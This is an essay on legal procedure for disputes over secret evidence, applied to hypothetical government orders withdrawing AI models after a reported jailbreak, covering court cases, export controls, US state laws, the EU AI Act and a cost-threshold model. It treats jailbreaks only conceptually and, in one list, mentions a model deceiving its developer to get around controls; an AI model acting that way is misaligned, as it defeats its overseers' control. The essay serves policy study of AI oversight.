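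In a 2009 case known as AF (No 3), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited what the government could keep from the excluded party. The case concerned control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects who had not been convicted. The judges ruled that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government could withhold its sources and the details of its evidence, but it had to disclose the gist of the allegations, however strong the secret evidence was. The Home Secretary later revoked the orders against AF and another suspect in the case instead of telling them more.

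Courts do not require a gist in every closed hearing. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office did not have to give one to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. The judges thought less was at stake for him than for someone under a control order. A company fighting for the right to sell a model would probably be closer to Tariq's position, since it would mainly stand to lose money.

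### What the advocates say about their own job

Special advocates have been among the procedure's harshest critics. One of them, Angus McCullough, argued in a paper for the Society of Conservative Lawyers that some of the unfairness is built in, but that the government makes it worse by failing to support the advocates properly. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, calls the procedure inherently unfair.

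The 2013 Act required an independent review after five years. The period to be reviewed ended in June 2018, but ministers didn't set the review's terms until February 2021, according to Parallel Parliament's *“Closed Material Procedure” Provisions in Justice and Security Act 2013* (2021). UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) pointed out that the government's submission to the review was not public when the special advocates replied to it. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, wrote the *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*, and the government replied to his recommendations in 2024. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) complained that officials had drafted their reply without consulting the advocates, who had repeatedly offered to help. He said he would not return to the role until the government had implemented Ouseley's recommendations.

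In its reply, the UK government defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security, because it lets judges consider sensitive evidence before they rule. This argument is reasonable, since under public interest immunity the judge may have to decide a case without its most important document, which could just as easily have helped the claimant. But a claimant who loses after a closed hearing may never find out why, and can't tell whether the advocate missed something obvious.

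### When an American agency restricts a company

American civil courts don't have special advocates. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case, and a claimant who can't win without that evidence loses. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* explains that judges are supposed to evaluate each claim of privilege themselves while giving the government some deference. In the 1953 case that established this rule, three widows sued over a military plane crash, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little, if anything, about the secret equipment on board.

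The privilege is mainly useful when someone sues the government for damages. If an agency has restricted a company's business, the company can also argue that the Constitution guarantees it a fair procedure. The leading case concerns Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, which bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon in 2012. The sites were close to US Navy training airspace. On the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had answered the committee's questions and met officials, but nobody had told it what the evidence against it was.

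In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ralls. The judges would not second-guess the president's view of the security risk, but they could decide whether the procedure was fair. They held that the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence, and give it a chance to reply. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) noted that no US appeals court had ever required this in a CFIUS case. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

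Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence, so this protection depends on how much the unclassified part of the file reveals. In a later case, the drone maker DJI challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company. *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported that the trial judge thought he might have to read the Pentagon's classified reasoning, because the unclassified part might not show whether the listing was justified. If he was right, DJI could have answered everything it was allowed to see without learning why it was listed.

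The D.C. Circuit strengthened the Ralls rule in August 2026. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on the same list without first showing it any evidence. Garcia (2026) wrote for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that companies must normally see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it before the decision becomes final, unless the government shows a particular reason for delay. The government had argued that advance notice might let companies hide their links to China, but the judges did not see how this applied to a publicly traded company that was already on the list. The government also argued that the mistake was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted. The court replied that nobody could know what difference a fair procedure would have made.

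Four days earlier, the same court had rejected DJI's claim that the procedure was unfair (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). DJI had argued only that the listing shut it out of its whole line of business, whereas Hesai had argued that it lost the right to compete for certain government contracts, which the court found easier to accept. A company's right to see the evidence against it can therefore depend on which harm its lawyers claim.

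An agency would have a stronger case for acting first if it believed attackers could use a jailbreak that same night. But it would still have to explain why showing its unclassified evidence to the developer, the only party that can repair the safeguards, would make the danger worse.

### The TikTok filings

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. When TikTok sued, the Justice Department filed statements by security officials with long passages blacked out and asked to show the full versions to the judges alone. TikTok asked the court to reject the secret filings or appoint a special master, an independent person who could examine them.

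The courts avoided the question by upholding the law on the public record alone, the D.C. Circuit in December 2024 and the Supreme Court in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered the classified evidence, because secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

TikTok lost its case even though the government admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated what American users saw. The judges accepted the government's prediction that China might do so. When judges defer this much, the government may not need its secret evidence. The same could happen in a dispute over an AI model, since an official can always predict that a narrow jailbreak will lead to a worse one.

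The main procedures treat secrecy very differently:

| Procedure | Who sees the secret evidence | What the affected party learns | If the government won't disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal trial | Judge, prosecutors, cleared defence lawyers | Enough for substantially the same defence | The judge dismisses charges or imposes a lesser penalty |
| British closed hearing | Judge, government, special advocate | A gist in some cases | If the judge has ordered disclosure, the government can't rely on the material or must concede a point |
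| British public interest immunity | Judge, to decide whether to withhold it | Nothing | Neither side can use it |
| US state secrets privilege | Sometimes the judge | Nothing | The case continues without it, or ends |
| US review of an agency's decision | Judge | The unclassified evidence | The judge can often still rely on it |

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 litigation with the US government seems to have involved no secret evidence. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and in early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws.

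In August, Anthropic won the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket. It gave its reasoning in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to models once the department was using them, that they did not change on their own, and that the department tested each new one first. The government did not dispute this. The court found that the department had misunderstood the technology, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if it had seen the reasoning beforehand. Anthropic had learned the factual basis for the decision only through the lawsuit.

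The second case could have involved secret evidence. Under *Title 41* of the U.S. Code, the government must give the company the unclassified record, but it can give classified material to the judges alone, and the court may never release it to the company. The judges can uphold a decision if either the record or the classified material supports it. However, the docket through late August in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no classified or sealed filings.

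The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was 2 to 1 and that the majority relied largely on a memo by the same official. The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch for Claude, but pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training. It also held that the department had needed to act quickly and could let Anthropic respond afterwards. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

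The two courts reached opposite results from what seems to have been much the same evidence because they applied different legal definitions of a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute the California ruling under the narrower definition. Open evidence didn't bring the courts to agreement, but it allowed Anthropic to refute the claim about a remote switch, which it could not have done if the memo had been classified.

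The Commerce Department issued the June order against Fable 5. Under the department's own rule, the government may give classified evidence to the judge alone if a company challenges an export-control decision in court, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*. The June order ended before any court ruled on it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the weapon's design from public sources, interviews and tours of government plants, without seeing any classified documents. The magazine planned to publish his article as an argument against nuclear secrecy. The Energy Department saw a draft and offered to help remove the sensitive parts, but the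 magazine refused.

The case, United States v. Progressive, was a dispute over uplift. The government accepted that much of the information was public, but said Morland had combined it in a way that would help another country build the weapon sooner. The magazine replied that any competent physicist could do the same in a library. Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government in March 1979. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He knew that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but feared that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

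Experts argued over the science in secret filings. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote for the defence that people could infer the article's main ideas from public sources. Jack Rosengren, a weapons expert working for the government, disagreed. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read these filings. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they didn't want the government to control what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers therefore couldn't discuss the most important evidence with them, even though Morland knew better than anyone where he had found each idea.

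That spring, a researcher working for the defence found government reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials said someone had declassified them by mistake. Warren kept the ban in place. In September, while an appeals court was considering the case, a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

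The ban lasted about six months. No appeals court decided whether it was lawful, and no court settled whether Kidder or Rosengren was right. Hansen's letter somewhat supports Kidder, because a second amateur had reached similar conclusions, but the case had given Hansen a reason to look and some idea of what to look for. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but a country that had done so would probably keep it secret.

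### What a court could do with a jailbreak

Suppose a government orders a developer to withdraw a model because of a jailbreak, and the developer sues. A court could handle the jailbreak itself fairly easily. The judge has to keep it from the public but has no reason to keep it from the developer, which needs to see the technique to block it. Anthropic, for example, already had a copy of Amazon's report. Courts routinely seal trade secrets and let only the judge, the lawyers and a few experts read them, and they could treat a prompt the same way.

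It is harder to deal with evidence that the government won't show the developer, such as intelligence about a foreign group that plans to use the jailbreak, or what an agency's own hackers can do without AI. For this, the developer would need a gist. A useless one might say only that "a partner has found a way to reach dangerous hacking abilities". The developer could deny it but could not answer it. A useful gist might say:

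- Testers asked a named version of the model to repair open-source code.
- It found security flaws in seven of ten attempts, and once wrote code that exploited a flaw.
- Nobody tried the same tasks on weaker models.
- An agency believes that a foreign group has the technique and wants to attack water companies.
- The government would lift the order if the technique failed in 99% of attempts.

The developer could rerun the first two items, make the missing comparison itself, and start on the repair. It still couldn't check the claim about the foreign group, but it would know from the gist that this claim was part of the case, and the agency would not have to name the group or its source. Anthropic received nothing this detailed in June. A gist like this one should stay between the parties, because an attacker could learn what to try from its first line.

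Somebody with a clearance would have to test the claim about the foreign group. A lawyer could ask how reliable the source was and whether the agency had considered other explanations. But the lawyer would struggle to judge whether the group could do the same damage with an older model, and would need help from a technical expert who also had a clearance. The best choice would probably be a university researcher or retired official whom both sides accepted.

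Some of the developer's employees may hold security clearances. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. A judge could ask why a cleared Anthropic engineer should not read the evidence. The agency might correctly reply that a clearance doesn't entitle someone to see every secret, or it might argue that the engineer could misuse the information to help the company. The agency would have more trouble justifying keeping the evidence from a cleared outside lawyer.

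The British rule against contact would cause more problems here than in most terrorism cases. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate might want to ask the developer whether Haiku 4.5 could also perform the task it describes. The developer could find out in an afternoon, but the advocate would need permission to ask, and the question might hint at what the evidence contained. The judge could partly avoid this problem by having the developer run a long list of tests before the closed hearing, or by letting the advocate's expert use the models directly.

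These procedures were designed on the assumption that the government has the important secrets. An AI developer usually knows more than the government about how its model works, what the safeguards block and what weaker models can do. If the government has made a technical mistake, as the Pentagon did about Claude, a closed hearing may exclude the only people who would notice it.

The developer can also have secrets that would hurt its own case. It may have tested the jailbreak on harder problems and got unfavourable results, or found signs in its records that customers had already misused the model. An adjudicator would need both sides to disclose evidence that hurts their own case. The U.S. Congress included a limited version of this requirement in the 1980 Act, under which prosecutors normally have to show the defence the evidence they will use to rebut any classified information the defence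 is allowed to use. A jailbreak case would need a similar duty on the developer, covering unfavourable test results and misuse attempts that got past its safeguards.

A court reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the information the agency had when it decided. Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models eighteen days after the June order. In an ordinary review, the judge might have refused to consider the comparison, even though it was the best public evidence about uplift. An agency can avoid this problem by reconsidering its decision when new tests arrive, and a judge can send the case back to the agency and order it to reconsider.

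The penalties for refusing to disclose evidence don't transfer well to AI disputes either. When prosecutors won't reveal a source, the judge can dismiss the charges, and one defendant may escape punishment. But if a judge responded to an agency's refusal by putting a dangerous model back on sale, the public would bear the risk. Judges are likely to be cautious about doing that. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered Anthropic's case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

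A judge could instead use one of the lesser penalties from American criminal trials. If the agency would not let even a cleared advocate examine its claim about the foreign group, the judge could disregard that claim and decide whether the remaining evidence justified the order. The agency could then keep its secret, but it would win only if the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order without that claim.

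## Legal powers, interim orders and the burden of proof

A judge can disregard a claim that an agency refuses to explain, but the case may not reach court. The June order rested on export-control law, which Congress has largely shielded from ordinary court review. Officials in California, New York and Brussels have newer powers over some of the same evidence, but under most of them a developer has little chance to dispute how serious a finding is. Someone may also have to decide quickly, before anyone has finished testing the claim.

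### The letter behind the June order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. It can publish a rule for everyone, or it can send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it publishes a broader rule. A letter takes effect immediately, and the company's customers may never see it. Bloomberg published the letter in this case on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

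Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

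Neither the statute nor the regulation fits very well. The statute (text on govinfo) allows interim controls on technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. Nobody has reported such a process for Anthropic's models. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

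It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have the power to control it.

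The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by asking them enormous numbers of questions, so the answers gradually give the technology away. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument would probably fail, because the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's compiled code as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The better reply, from Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

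### Getting the order reviewed

Hesai and DJI challenged the Pentagon under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for suing a federal agency. But the export-control statute (text on FindLaw) exempts most decisions made under it from that Act. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company tried to get off an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit said that a company must show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". An ordinary mistake about the facts isn't enough, so a developer could prove that a jailbreak was trivial and still lose.

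A developer could also bring a constitutional claim, as Ralls did, but at most it would get the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. To have an order suspended while the case is pending, a company normally has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour suspension.

BIS's own appeal rules, *Appeals and Judicial Review*, give anyone directly harmed by an administrative action 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The under secretary may grant an informal hearing, must decide within a "reasonable time", and must give written reasons. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. The rules exclude several kinds of decision from appeal, but not is-informed letters, so Anthropic could probably have used the procedure. But the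 Commerce Secretary had signed the letter, so the company would have been asking his subordinate to overrule him.

That subordinate, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body, when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. He also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. If CAISI did assess the jailbreak before 12 June, publishing its conclusion alone would have answered one of the main criticisms of the order.

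One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court has decided whether the letter was lawful. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process the president set up ten days before the letter.

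### The clearinghouse and the auditors

That process comes from Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to find and validate software flaws, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could be well suited to checking whether the flaws found by a jailbroken model are real. Its duties don't include judging whether the jailbreak itself is serious, or whether an older model could have found the same flaws. When Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary on 11 June, the deadline for creating the clearinghouse was still three weeks away.

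The order also sets up a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so Commerce did not violate it by sending the letter. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has overrated its model has no right of appeal under it.

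Outsiders may not know how the voluntary reviews work either. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish its framework, arguing that the public must be able to oversee any system for reviewing these models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, added outside auditors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026) summed up the companies' side of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

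In December, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

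An auditor who already knows a company's systems could test a reported jailbreak quickly. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and none of the published commitments gives a finder or an agency the right to ask for a test. Amazon, which found the Fable 5 jailbreak, isn't one of the six signatories.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

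The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A jailbreak that has hurt nobody fits none of these. Even if the government's account is right, Amazon's finding probably would not have had to be reported.

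SB 53 is more useful for its rules on evidence. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and officials who pass one on must consider the danger to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. A company may redact the safety documents it has to publish, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. That version would then be available for a later adjudicator to read, although the company would still hold it.

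The California law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer by showing that an older chatbot gives the same one. Anthropic's severity scale allows that comparison, so the same answer could score zero on the scale and still count as a catastrophic risk under the law.

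New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It also lets companies redact what they publish. Both states can seek fines, but neither law creates a power to take a model offline. These laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

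### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A dispute could start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons. The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer and either evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,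 whichever is higher.

After that, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order the developer to reduce the risk only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the Act does not set this condition for the harsher measures, such as withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate.

Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and security information, ask only for what they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties cover a working jailbreak reasonably well. But the AI Office's power to demand evidence applies to the developer, so if a finder such as Amazon declined to share its report, the office would have to reproduce the jailbreak from whatever the developer had.

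The developer also has a right to be heard. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also challenge the measure in the EU's courts, though suing doesn't automatically suspend it.

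| Power | Can officials compel evidence? | Can they restrict the model? | Can the developer contest severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Not through the letter, though Commerce can subpoena records | Yes, immediately | Probably by appeal to BIS, barely in court |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No | No |
| California and New York | Incident reports | No | Only indirectly, if the state seeks a fine |
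| EU AI Act | Yes, from the developer | Yes | Yes, at a hearing and then in court |

Only the EU has a real procedure for contesting severity, but it has no agreed scale for measuring it. The Commission would both investigate and judge a case until it reached a court. Ten working days is a reasonable time to rerun tests on weaker models, but it is useless if attackers already have the jailbreak.

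### When the decision can't wait

Suppose officials must either restrict a model now or leave it alone. They think the claim against it is true with probability p. If they restrict it and the claim is false, the restriction causes a loss of C. If they leave it alone and the claim is true, the avoidable loss is L.

The expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of waiting is p × L. Restricting is better when:

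p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so officials should restrict if:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

L has to be a net figure. A justified restriction also costs users something, so L is the harm it prevents minus that cost.

Suppose there are claims about two hypothetical models, and each claim has a 20% chance of being true. Model A has few users and could help attackers a great deal. Hospitals and security teams depend on Model B, and its alleged jailbreak would add less to what attackers can already do.

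| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| C, needless restriction | $50 million | $300 million |
| L, avoidable loss | $450 million | $100 million |
| Threshold, C ÷ (C + L) | 10% | 75% |
| Expected cost of restricting | $40 million | $240 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | $90 million | $20 million |
| Better choice at p = 20% | Restrict | Wait |

Officials can therefore be right to restrict Model A even though the claim against it is probably false. If the claim turns out to be false, that alone won't show that they made a bad decision.

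### What one day of testing is worth

Suppose a tester can do a partial review in a day, and the review comes out positive for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A positive result raises p from 20% to 67%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5%.

For Model A, a negative result takes p below the 10% threshold, so officials should lift the restriction. For Model B, even a positive result leaves p below 75%, so this review can't change the decision. A second, independent positive result would raise p to 94% and justify a restriction. Before paying for a review, officials should check whether any possible result would change their decision.

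They also have to decide whether to pause Model A during the day of testing. Suppose the restriction would last 20 days and both kinds of cost build up evenly. Restricting the model for the full period without testing has an expected cost of $40 million. Leaving it on during a day of testing, then following the result, costs about $25 million. Pausing it for that day instead lowers the cost to about $23 million. The short pause is the cheapest option, but most of the saving comes from the test.

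In practice, losses don't build up evenly over time. An attacker might do most of the damage on the first night, which favours pausing. But a shutdown can drive customers away on the first day, and they may not come back when the model is restored. A pause also can't produce a useful test if the developer doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic was in that position in June, according to the source who spoke to Axios.

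A milder restriction can lower the threshold. If sending every cybersecurity request to a weaker model cost Model A's developer $5 million and prevented the same loss, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 1%.

### Why both sides will dispute L

The rule isn't neutral in practice, because L depends on uplift, which is itself disputed. If weaker models can do everything the jailbroken one can, restricting it prevents almost no harm. L is then close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, and hardly any evidence could justify the restriction. That was in effect Anthropic's argument. An official who thinks the jailbreak exposes the full abilities of Mythos might put L at $50 billion. With C at $50 million, the threshold is then 0.1%, and almost any credible report would justify the restriction.

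Both sides also have to estimate p and L for the same claim. The probability that Amazon's technique worked was close to 100%, since Anthropic confirmed it. The probability that it gave access to everything Mythos could do was much lower. Someone who takes p from the first claim and L from the second will always conclude that the model should go offline. An adjudicator can prevent this by writing the claim in one sentence before anyone estimates either number.

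C is easier to estimate but can still be exaggerated. Legion said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, as Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argued that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The harm to defenders is hard to count because it is also a security loss. For example, a hospital might be hacked because its security team lost a tool, which is the kind of harm the restriction was supposed to prevent.

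An agency is unlikely to agree on dollar figures with a company it is about to shut down, but each side could state the lowest value of L at which it would support a restriction. If those values are close, the two sides mainly disagree about the facts and a test may help, but testing the prompt again probably won't help if the values are far apart.

### Grounded aircraft and suspended drugs

Other regulators have had to act before the facts were settled for much longer than AI officials have.

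| US power | Evidence required | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding a type of aircraft | An air-safety emergency that needs immediate action | None fixed, but the regulator must start a proceeding at once | To a federal appeals court |
| Suspending a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency | The same | A final ruling within 60 days of an appeal | To a separate safety board, which can review the claimed emergency within 5 days |
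| Suspending a drug's approval at once | An "imminent hazard to the public health" | None fixed | An expedited hearing |
| Is-informed letter used in June | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | None | Probably to BIS, with no automatic pause |

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how regulators can reach different decisions from nearly the same evidence. After a second crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators soon followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then changed its mind on 13 March when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. The other regulators were right to act earlier, on a lower probability that the aircraft was unsafe. The grounding lasted 20 months.

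The FAA also had an estimate of L. After the first crash, its analysts calculated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a repair. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, from a congressional investigation, so nobody outside could question the decision in time to change it.

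The drug power is stricter about who can use it, because the health secretary has to make the decision personally. That seems to have happened only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin. The secretary considered how severe and likely the harm would be during the ordinary procedure, whether that procedure would probably end in withdrawal anyway, what patients would risk by losing the drug, and whether something else could protect them. This is very close to weighing p, L and C. He also gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

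Regulators in both cases had bodies or wreckage to examine, and the manufacturer could examine the same evidence. With a jailbreak, officials may be acting on a demonstration that has harmed nobody, so they will usually be less sure of both p and L. This gives them even more reason to copy the five-day review that pilots and airlines get. In that review, a board outside the agency decides only whether there is an emergency. If it finds none, it suspends the order and the case continues at normal speed.

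### Who should have to prove the claim

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. How strong the evidence must be is a separate question, which the threshold rule roughly answers. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, which is the right standard only if C and L are equal.

The best argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it has the model, the usage records and the staff to test a claim overnight. It also earns the profits. A finder may have succeeded once and have no way to learn how much further the technique goes. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive called for something similar, mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s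 Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

A developer can't prove that no jailbreak will ever give access to a dangerous capability, however many tests it runs without finding one. If every accusation forced the developer to prove this, a rival or a hostile official could keep a model offline just by making new accusations.

One reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction is that most of the people who lose the model have done nothing wrong. Another is that the government may be the only party that knows how good its secret evidence is. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the order, asked who gets to cut off access "and based on what evidence". Export law already has a clearer standard for blacklisting some foreign companies. Officials need reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts", while the regulation behind the June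 letter, as BIS publishes it, requires only an "unacceptable risk". Moloney (2025) finds even the blacklist too opaque and wants officials to give listed companies reasons based on facts.

The weakness of this position is that an agency may be unable to prove anything without the developer's help. If the developer delays, an attack might demonstrate the dangerous capability before the agency can prove it exists.

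Dividing the burden of proof makes more sense than giving all of it to one side. Whoever wants the restriction should show that the finding reproduces and say what harm they expect. That could be enough to keep the model offline for a few days. The developer should then have to produce results from the tests that only it can run, including tests on problems that weaker models fail. If it refuses, the adjudicator can assume that the results were bad. To keep the model offline longer, the agency should have to persuade an outsider.

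The arithmetic supports a burden of proof that grows with time. Suppose Model A's developer deploys a classifier that removes 99% of the danger. L falls from $450 million to $4.5 million, but another 20 days offline would still cost $50 million, so the threshold rises from 10% to 92%.

### What a public ruling can contain

Just Security suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the nature of the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models might have the same problem. Anthropic published much of this on 30 June without printing a prompt. An adjudicator could safely publish at least as much:

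- the model and version, the parties, the dates and the legal power used
- the exact claim, in one sentence, and who had to prove it
- how many attempts succeeded, and who ran them
- the broad type of harm, such as "finding flaws in software"
- the severity score on each axis, and the baseline behind it
- how the model and the baseline tools performed on the same tasks, as totals
- how confident the adjudicator is, and any dissent
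- what kind of material the ruling leaves out, why, and who checked that the reason was genuine
- the restriction, the date it expires, and the test the developer must pass to end it sooner
- a cryptographic fingerprint of the full ruling

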